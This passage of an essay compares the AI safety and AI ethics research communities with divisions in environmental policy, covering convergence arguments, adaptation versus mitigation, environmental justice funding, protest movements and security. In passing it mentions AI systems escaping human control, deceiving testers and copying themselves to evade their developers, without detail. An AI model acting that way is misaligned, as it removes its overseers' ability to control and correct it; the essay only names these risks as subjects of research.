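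A more serious worry is that the richer field would absorb the poorer one. Bo and colleagues compare AI safety and ethics with human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, which began in computer science and engineering. Researchers from other disciplines joined later, but colleagues often misread or sidelined their interviews and other qualitative work, and such methods gained acceptance only after deliberate campaigning. In a merged AI field, ethicists would start with much less money than safety researchers, and from separate donors. Even if nobody set out to exclude them, reviewers who preferred benchmarks could give lower marks to studies without one, and younger researchers would soon notice and might avoid such work.

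Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that a joint event can also produce "an appearance of unity without substantive integration". People may divide the work so neatly that no one studies how the parts affect each other. Some may borrow the other side's language to hide how little they have done about its concerns. For instance, a company could describe its model as "safe and ethical" after testing whether it could help someone make biological weapons and adding a paragraph on fairness.

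Even people who sincerely want to unite the fields can exaggerate how much the fields agree. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the 2023 moratorium as evidence that the two communities share a critique of unrestrained AI. Yet Mitchell and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors had publicly rejected the letter that proposed it. "Safe and ethical AI" could also become the kind of empty phrase that Stix and Maas feared. IASEAI can include both members who think extinction is likely within ten years and members who think it is a fantasy, but they would probably disagree about how it should spend its money.

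Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh nonetheless count IASEAI among the existing attempts to bridge safety and ethics. They distinguish between connecting communities, worldviews and problems, and recommend starting with problems. Safety and ethics researchers could design an evaluation together, or attack the same model from their own perspectives, without settling whether the far future matters more than present injustice. They also suggest workshops where the two sides openly argue against each other. They expect shared problems to bring the communities closer over time, but they studied papers rather than people, so they can't tell from their study whether that happens.

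Their advice avoids most of the objections. No one has to give up a specialism or hide a disagreement, and an ethicist who dislikes the result can leave. The advice also provides a more useful standard for judging IASEAI than the number of members or Nobel laureates. The joint sessions of 2026 were a step in this direction, but a discussion at the end of a session demands much less than designing a test together.

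### What gets in the way

Bo and colleagues surveyed safety and ethics researchers, partly by recruiting at IASEAI's 2026 conference, to find out why the two fields so seldom study people directly, for example through interviews, surveys and experiments. They wrote to attendees who had published at least one paper or held a senior position, and found others through social media and searches for influential papers. Of the 93 researchers who completed the survey, 32 did technical work, 26 sociotechnical work, 25 governance, and 10 worked on normative questions, such as which values a system should have. About 71% worked in academia and 91% lived in North America or Europe.

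The participants rated how often they used various methods and how useful they found them, both in their own work and for four imagined risks. They also rated what had stopped them from doing more research with people. Bo and colleagues then interviewed 17 researchers at greater length. At least ten of them already had some experience with such research or similar work, so the interviews probably overstate the enthusiasm for it.

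Researchers in all four groups agreed that the field needs more evidence of how AI affects people, but they disagreed about which methods produce useful evidence. Even several of the technical researchers, the group least interested in studying people, were unhappy with their own field's tests. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric", such as an arbitrary score from 0 to 100 for something as complicated as harm.

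The biggest obstacles were shortages of time, money and people to study. Many researchers also lacked training in these methods or met resistance from supervisors and institutions. IASEAI could help with several of these problems, for example by paying for small pilot studies or by putting an engineer who has a model to test in touch with a sociologist who knows how to recruit the people the model affects.

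Some joint work doesn't involve studying people. Two engineers, one from each field, could build a test together, and they would face different obstacles. More money could also produce more bad research. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", where researchers include people only for show. For example, a lab might ask 20 of its own staff to rate a chatbot's tone, then present the result as evidence that the chatbot is safe for someone in a mental health crisis.

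## The same divisions in environmental policy

IASEAI's founders assume that people who disagree about which harms matter most can still build one field. Environmentalists have argued over similar questions since the 1970s, and the outcomes of some of those arguments are now known. They have disagreed about whether to protect nature for its own sake or for people's, and about whether adapting to climate change undermines efforts to prevent it. Poorer communities have accused the big environmental groups of ignoring them, and moderates have worried that militants would damage their reputation.

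### Hunters, birdwatchers and the convergence hypothesis

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every remaining plant and animal. As Minteer recounts in *A New Ethics for Environmental Protection*, Routley argued that this would not be wrong under traditional Western ethics, because only people counted and no other people were left. Many environmental philosophers concluded that nature must have value of its own. Most American environmental law instead protects nature for its benefits to people. It protects wetlands, for example, for flood control, water supply and recreation.

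Bryan Norton argued in his 1991 book *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* that this disagreement matters much less for policy than philosophers think. According to his convergence hypothesis, people who value nature for itself will support the same policies as people who care only about human beings, provided that both are consistent and the second group considers all human interests, including beauty, spiritual experience and the needs of future generations. He reasoned that what each group values depends on healthy ecosystems. If a marsh dries out, the grandchildren of hunters and birdwatchers alike will lose its ducks. Norton's claim is stronger than the one behind the alliances over American state AI laws, whose members had to agree on only one measure at a time.

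Norton also described how such an alliance can end. Two people stop a strip mine in a wilderness, one because the place is sacred and the other because people hike there. The hiker then joins the local chamber of commerce in asking for a bigger car park, and the former ally opposes it because easy access would diminish the place.

The philosopher J. Baird Callicott called Norton's prediction "dead wrong". Brian Steverson, in *Contextualism and Norton's Convergence Hypothesis*, objected that Norton's approach would let species disappear even when people could bear the cost of saving them. Rolston, in *Converging versus Reconstituting Environmental Ethics*, gives several cases where the two sides seem to want different things. A rare Californian insect, the Delhi Sands flower-loving fly, stood in the way of a hospital and of an industrial development with 20,000 jobs. Rolston doubts that anyone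 could justify saving the fly by its usefulness to people. He also describes how two to three million ducks and geese a year died slowly after swallowing spent lead shot. Ducks breed fast enough that hunters still had plenty to shoot, so hunters and weapons manufacturers resisted steel shot for decades. In Rolston's account, people who minded the birds' suffering got the policy changed.

Rolston also suspects that no case could count against the hypothesis. When critics bring up wolves, Norton replies that future generations would miss the experience of a real wilderness, and an ingenious person can find some such human interest in almost any species. The objection is serious because Norton presented convergence as an empirical claim that evidence could refute. He did concede that the interests of humans and other species usually, but not always, converge.

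McShane (2007), in *Anthropocentrism vs. Nonanthropocentrism*, raised a different problem. She accepted for the sake of argument that the two sides would support the same policies, but thought that ethics is also about how to feel. In her view, people can't love something they value only for serving human interests. Norton (2008), in *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of 'Love'*, replied that he loved wolves and his dog Max. The exchange suggests that two groups can agree about what to do and still disagree about the right way to care.

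Surveys give some support to both sides. For *Values, Ethics, and Attitudes Toward National Forest Management* (1999), Manning, Valliere and Minteer sent questionnaires about a national forest to 1,500 Vermont households in 1995 and received 612 replies. Respondents endorsed both human-centred and nature-centred ethics, and most wanted officials to manage the forest as a whole rather than mainly for timber. Minteer and Manning's *Convergence in environmental values* (2000), which probably used the same data, concluded that the Vermont public's views supported "a generalized version" of Norton's thesis.

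However, respondents' values and ethics together explained about 60% of the variation in their attitudes to managing the forest. If all values led to the same policies, that figure would be close to zero. *Demographic influences on environmental value orientations and normative beliefs*, a survey of 960 Colorado residents, likewise found that how much priority people gave nature over humans predicted their views on managing national forests.

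The Vermont result weakens Norton's argument less than it seems to. When the researchers analysed ethics separately from other values, people who thought nature mattered for the quality of human life and people who thought all living things had a right to exist both tended to favour managing the forest as a whole. People who saw nature as a storehouse of raw materials tended to oppose it, but Norton never expected their views to converge with anyone else's. The important split in Vermont seems to have been between narrow and broad ideas of what nature is for.

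Conservation professionals are less divided than their public arguments suggest. *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided* (Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 9,264 conservationists in 149 countries and found no separate camps. Only 5.4% opposed people-centred conservation, and only 2.3% opposed a science-led approach that puts species and ecosystems first, so the great majority supported both. The survey spread through mailing lists and social media, so the sample isn't representative. It also didn't make respondents choose between wildlife and human development. One of the few questions that came close was whether it is acceptable to displace people to create a protected area, and it was among the most divisive.

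Most AI researchers could probably support work on both discrimination and loss of control in the same way. But Norton's reason for expecting convergence is weaker in AI. Someone who saves a marsh for hunting also saves it for frogs, without extra work. A few AI policies work like this. Giving outside researchers access to models, for example, helps people who test for bias as well as people who test for deception. But a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a biological weapon doesn't help a job applicant whom the chatbot has ranked too low. Discrimination was in much the same position as Rolston's fly when the drafters of the EU's code of practice wanted a short list of compulsory risks.

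### When adaptation meant surrender

Governments can respond to climate change by cutting greenhouse-gas emissions (mitigation) or by preparing for its effects (adaptation). Most now say they are doing both, but environmentalists used to avoid talking about adaptation. In 1992 Al Gore, soon to become American vice-president, called it a "kind of laziness". According to an *Economist* article quoted in Pielke (2008), *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, environmentalists compared adaptation to putting out a fire on the Titanic when the ship needed to change course. Some AI safety researchers have also used the Titanic as a comparison to belittle work on bias.

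Environmentalists feared that if people believed they could cope with a warmer climate, they would stop trying to prevent one. The policy scholars Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) argued against this view in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, published in *Nature*. They pointed out that emissions cuts would take decades to noticeably affect the climate. People were also becoming more vulnerable for other reasons, such as building on coasts, and developing countries were asking for help with the damage.

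Pielke and colleagues gave the example of flooding in the Philippines, where officials had begun to worry about the sea rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year. But people were pumping out so much groundwater that the land was sinking by several centimetres a year, and in places by more than ten. If the land sinks by 5 centimetres and the sea rises by 3 millimetres, the rising sea accounts for less than 6% of the change. They concluded that the political obsession with emissions was distracting officials from the main causes of flooding. Both sides in the climate debate therefore complained of distraction, one by adaptation and the other by mitigation, whereas in AI the complaint has come mostly from ethicists.

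Adaptation entered policy gradually. Developing countries pressed for it in the Delhi Declaration of 2002, and Britain's Stern Review of the economics of climate change treated it as essential in 2006. By 2008 Gore had changed his mind, saying he used to think that adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention". The Paris Agreement of 2015 set a global goal for it. Even so, the Climate Policy Initiative, which tracks climate finance, estimated in 2023 that adaptation received only about 5% of the world total.

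Part of the reason may be how climate negotiators defined adaptation. Pielke and colleagues complained that the UN climate convention treated it as a cost of failing to cut emissions. Rich countries were supposed to help with the extra harm caused by greenhouse gases, but a town can't build only the 6% of a sea wall needed because of climate change. AI ethicists have a similar reason to be wary when safety funders support work on fairness because it may help prevent a catastrophe. The funders may pay only for the parts of that work that serve their purpose.

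### Does worrying about one risk crowd out another?

*Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship* (Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash, 2018) sets out two predictions about how learning about adaptation affects people's support for cutting emissions. It might weaken support by making climate change seem manageable, or strengthen it by making people realise how expensive the damage will be.

Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, found no sign in two experiments that learning about adaptation reduces support for mitigation. In one experiment, political moderates who learned about adaptation gave climate change a higher priority than those in the control groups, but the other experiment did not reproduce this. The lack of a negative effect may not hold for every kind of message. A German experiment with 2,182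 participants suggested that descriptions of local climate damage can push people towards adaptation and away from mitigation.

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed a more general version of this concern in the 2000s. According to her "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one danger they worry less about others. She drew on a study of Argentine farmers whose concern about the climate fell as their concern about politics rose, even though the climate risk had not fallen.

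The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test because it gave almost everyone something new to worry about. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen. Participants rated climate change as a bigger threat than the virus. Matthew Sisco and colleagues concluded in 2023 that attention is limited in a way that worry is not. They found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose, but that people who worried more about the virus did not worry less about the climate.

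The finding about worry fits Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines about AI. But the pandemic was a far bigger shock than any open letter, so the fall in attention to climate change can't show how much attention the 2023 letters drew away from discrimination.

In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate practitioner who read up on AI safety in the summer of 2026 asks whether safety researchers are repeating the mistake over adaptation. The practitioner quotes researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who argue that controlling which AI systems get built becomes harder as more developers can build them. These researchers want more effort to go into helping society withstand those systems. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave defenders a head start on attackers, is a good example of such adaptation.

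But work on discrimination isn't adaptation in this sense. A sea wall protects against the effects of the same emissions that a carbon tax would cut, whereas discrimination by a hiring chatbot that learned from prejudiced managers doesn't have the same cause as a future system escaping human control. Adaptation also has limits when the danger is extinction, because humanity couldn't recover the way a town can rebuild after a flood it failed to prepare for.

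### The letters to the Group of Ten

In January 1990 the Gulf Coast Tenants Organization, based in Louisiana, wrote to the "Group of Ten", the largest American environmental organisations, which included the Sierra Club, the National Audubon Society and the Natural Resources Defense Council. In March more than 100 activists signed a second letter, organised by the SouthWest Organizing Project in New Mexico. The activists accused the ten of protecting nature at the expense of working people and people of colour, who suffered most from pollution but had little say in the organisations' decisions. In the second letter, they asked the ten to stop working in communities of colour within 60 days, and not to resume until people from those communities made up 35% to 40% of their staff.

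Some things changed fairly quickly. In October 1991, leaders of the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council spoke at a national summit of activists of colour, where delegates adopted 17 principles of environmental justice. Several of the big groups later set up environmental justice programmes. In 1994 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to deal with pollution that fell disproportionately on minorities and the poor. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, as he did President Biden's order on AI.

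Staffing changed much less. In 2014 the sociologist Dorceta Taylor found that people of colour made up no more than 16% of the staff of environmental organisations, though they were more than a third of the American population.

Funding changed even more slowly. *Environmental Justice and Philanthropy*, a 2020 study by the Tishman Environment and Design Center at the New School in New York, examined grants by twelve of the largest environmental funders. About 1.3% of the $1.34 billion they awarded in 2016 and 2017 went to environmental justice organisations. The study concentrated on the Midwest and the Gulf South, so the national share may have been different. In 2021 a network of donors of colour began asking foundations to pledge 30% of their American climate funding to groups led by people of colour.

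AI ethicists make some of the same complaints about AI safety. They say that a well-funded community decides which harms count as serious, and that few of the people already being harmed take part in the decision. Funding is also similarly uneven, and in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, the five recipients closest to AI ethics received less than 3% of the money. The big environmental groups accepted much of the criticism in principle within two years, but 30 years later their funders still gave justice groups very little. An invitation to speak at an AI safety conference is therefore a poor sign that ethicists will get funding.

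In other ways the comparison is unfair to AI safety. The Group of Ten claimed to speak for the environment as a whole and worked in places where the activists lived. Most safety researchers don't claim to represent rejected job applicants, although the filters some of them build can harm speakers of African American English. AI ethics also has its own conferences and the backing of foundations worth billions, whereas the tenants and community organisers of 1990 had very little of either.

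### The same parties as the oil companies

The close ties between AI safety advocates and AI companies have seemed to have no environmental parallel. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Scott Alexander (2022) asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which Greenpeace and Exxon went to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety already worked this way. Two of its biggest research teams were at OpenAI and DeepMind, and people worried about safety had helped to found both companies, as well as Anthropic.

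Alexander thought the case for turning against the companies was weak. Shaming them would mostly hurt the companies that care about being shamed, and their less careful rivals would move ahead. Safety researchers would also lose their jobs at the companies and their access to the latest models. Other AI researchers might see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts thinks there is a deeper reason for the closeness between safety researchers and the people building AI. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, he argues that both believe humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that advanced AI is the best way to reach it. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to make that AI safe. He compares safety researchers to environmentalists who accept continued fossil fuel use and try to make it cleaner, for example with safer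 pipelines or carbon capture equipment.

He says most environmentalists want either less economic activity or energy from other sources. He would like more people in AI to be like the second group and work directly on curing diseases or producing cheap energy, instead of building a general AI to do it.

The contrast with environmentalists is less sharp than Alexander made it. Cambridge Conservation Initiative's *Conservationists share ‘core aims’ but clash over ways forward, study finds* reports that 84% of conservationists in Sandbrook and colleagues' survey thought corporations could be "a positive force for conservation". Only 52% thought their movement should work with capitalism, and this subject divided them most, more than whether nature or people came first.

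AI safety may be moving the same way. Since Alexander wrote, part of the community has publicly said that Anthropic is not a safe company, while many other members still work there. He also suggested that safety advocates might one day have to join a coalition with trade unions, conservatives hostile to technology and people concerned about fairness, which they did in 2025.

### When militants help moderates

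Some safety activists now want a mass movement like the climate movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes protests and hunger strikes outside AI companies. It quotes Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, a former environmental campaigner, who says climate activists learned decades ago not to trust industry. Other people in AI safety think such a movement would ruin the reputation of the experts who talk quietly to legislators.

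Sociologists call the influence of militants on moderates the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines, who popularised the term in the 1980s, studied the income of American civil-rights organisations. Donations to moderate groups rose sharply in the 1960s as more militant ones became prominent, probably because donors wanted to support an alternative. At least in that case, the two wings did not compete for a fixed amount of money.

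In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported two experiments that helped explain when this happens. The experiments had 2,772 participants in total and covered the animal-rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used violence or damaged property. The moderates looked less radical by comparison. Radical tactics produced this effect, but radical demands alone did not.

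In earlier experiments with Chloe Kovacheff, Feinberg and Willer had also found that extreme protests, such as blocking a motorway, reduced support for the movement behind them. The two results are compatible if people distinguish between the groups. A militant group can then lose supporters while winning some for a moderate group, but if the public sees only one movement, both will lose support.

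Real protests provide some evidence too. Researchers including Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the campaign group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Rogers also told Transformer that Insulate Britain's roadblocks were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation and helped moderate groups win policy changes. That case is less clear, because energy prices rose steeply soon after the protests and gave the government another reason to act.

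Leicht (2025), in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, accepts that militants can help moderates but doubts that they would in AI safety, because the public and politicians couldn't tell the two groups apart. The groups often share funders. In 2026, for instance, the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded PauseAI Global and research organisations in the same round.

The experiments give him another argument, which he doesn't use. PauseAI makes a radical demand but forbids its members to break the law. If radical demands alone don't make moderates look better, PauseAI's campaigns may do little for the groups that want audits and transparency.

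Leicht also thinks a movement that has rallied behind one demand can't easily switch to another, which is a problem because safety researchers keep changing their minds about which policies would help. A big movement would have to attract people who care more about jobs, inequality or discrimination, and he expects those causes to take it over. He prefers narrow groups with a clear constituency, such as the youth organisation Encode. He also fears that opponents would dismiss genuine public concern as something donors had paid for. He thinks senators rejected the ban on state AI laws in 2025 partly because the opposition was plainly genuine.

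Rogers thinks many experts underestimate the public. She sees the variety of the climate movement as a strength, since some groups try to change how people think while others buy shares in energy companies or campaign for particular candidates. She says the shared goal of limiting warming holds these groups together, and wonders whether groups as different as those in AI safety and ethics could agree on a goal like that. The comparison is probably weakest here, because AI campaigners have no public measure of success like the figure for how much the Earth has warmed.

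American environmentalism also shows how a broad movement can lose half its potential supporters. Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* that it became partisan partly because activists allied themselves with the Democrats and gave up on Republicans. They suffered two damaging defeats in the 1990s, over an energy tax and the Kyoto Protocol on emissions. Environmental organisations also adopted their allies' positions on unrelated subjects. As Heninger says, more people will agree with a group about the environment alone than about all of the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

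Heninger admits that one movement is a narrow basis for advice, and that fossil fuel companies deserve more of the blame. But his point about unrelated subjects is relevant to merging AI safety and AI ethics. A conservative who fears that humans will lose control of AI may not join an organisation that also campaigns against racial discrimination by algorithms.

### Why security is different

Norton's hypothesis and the dispute over environmental justice both apply best to the relationship between AI ethics and AI safety. Norton's hypothesis helps to explain how people with different values can support the same rules, and the environmental justice dispute helps to explain why one group may still resent the other's power to set priorities. The arguments about militants and moderates and about how closely to associate with the companies take place mostly within AI safety.

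Mitigation and adaptation resemble AI safety and AI security more than either resembles AI ethics. A safety researcher who tries to stop companies from releasing a dangerous model is doing something like mitigation, and a security engineer who fixes the software that the model might attack is doing something like adaptation. But security differs from climate adaptation because attackers change their methods to get around a defence, whereas a sea wall only has to be high enough.

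Poachers are probably the closest thing conservation has to attackers. Rolston describes how the Royal Nepalese Army guards the tigers of Chitwan National Park, and poachers, like hackers, can learn where the patrols go. But the soldiers carry out a policy that others decided on. They are not a separate community of environmentalists with their own theories, conferences and claims on the movement's money.

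Environmental history is little help in predicting how AI security will get on with the other two communities, because protecting fossil fuel companies from attackers is separate from environmentalism. In May 2021, criminals broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which then shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days. Computer security specialists helped restart it, but they were not generally seen as part of the environmental movement. In AI, by contrast, the same team may work to stop thieves from copying a model and to stop the model from copying itself.
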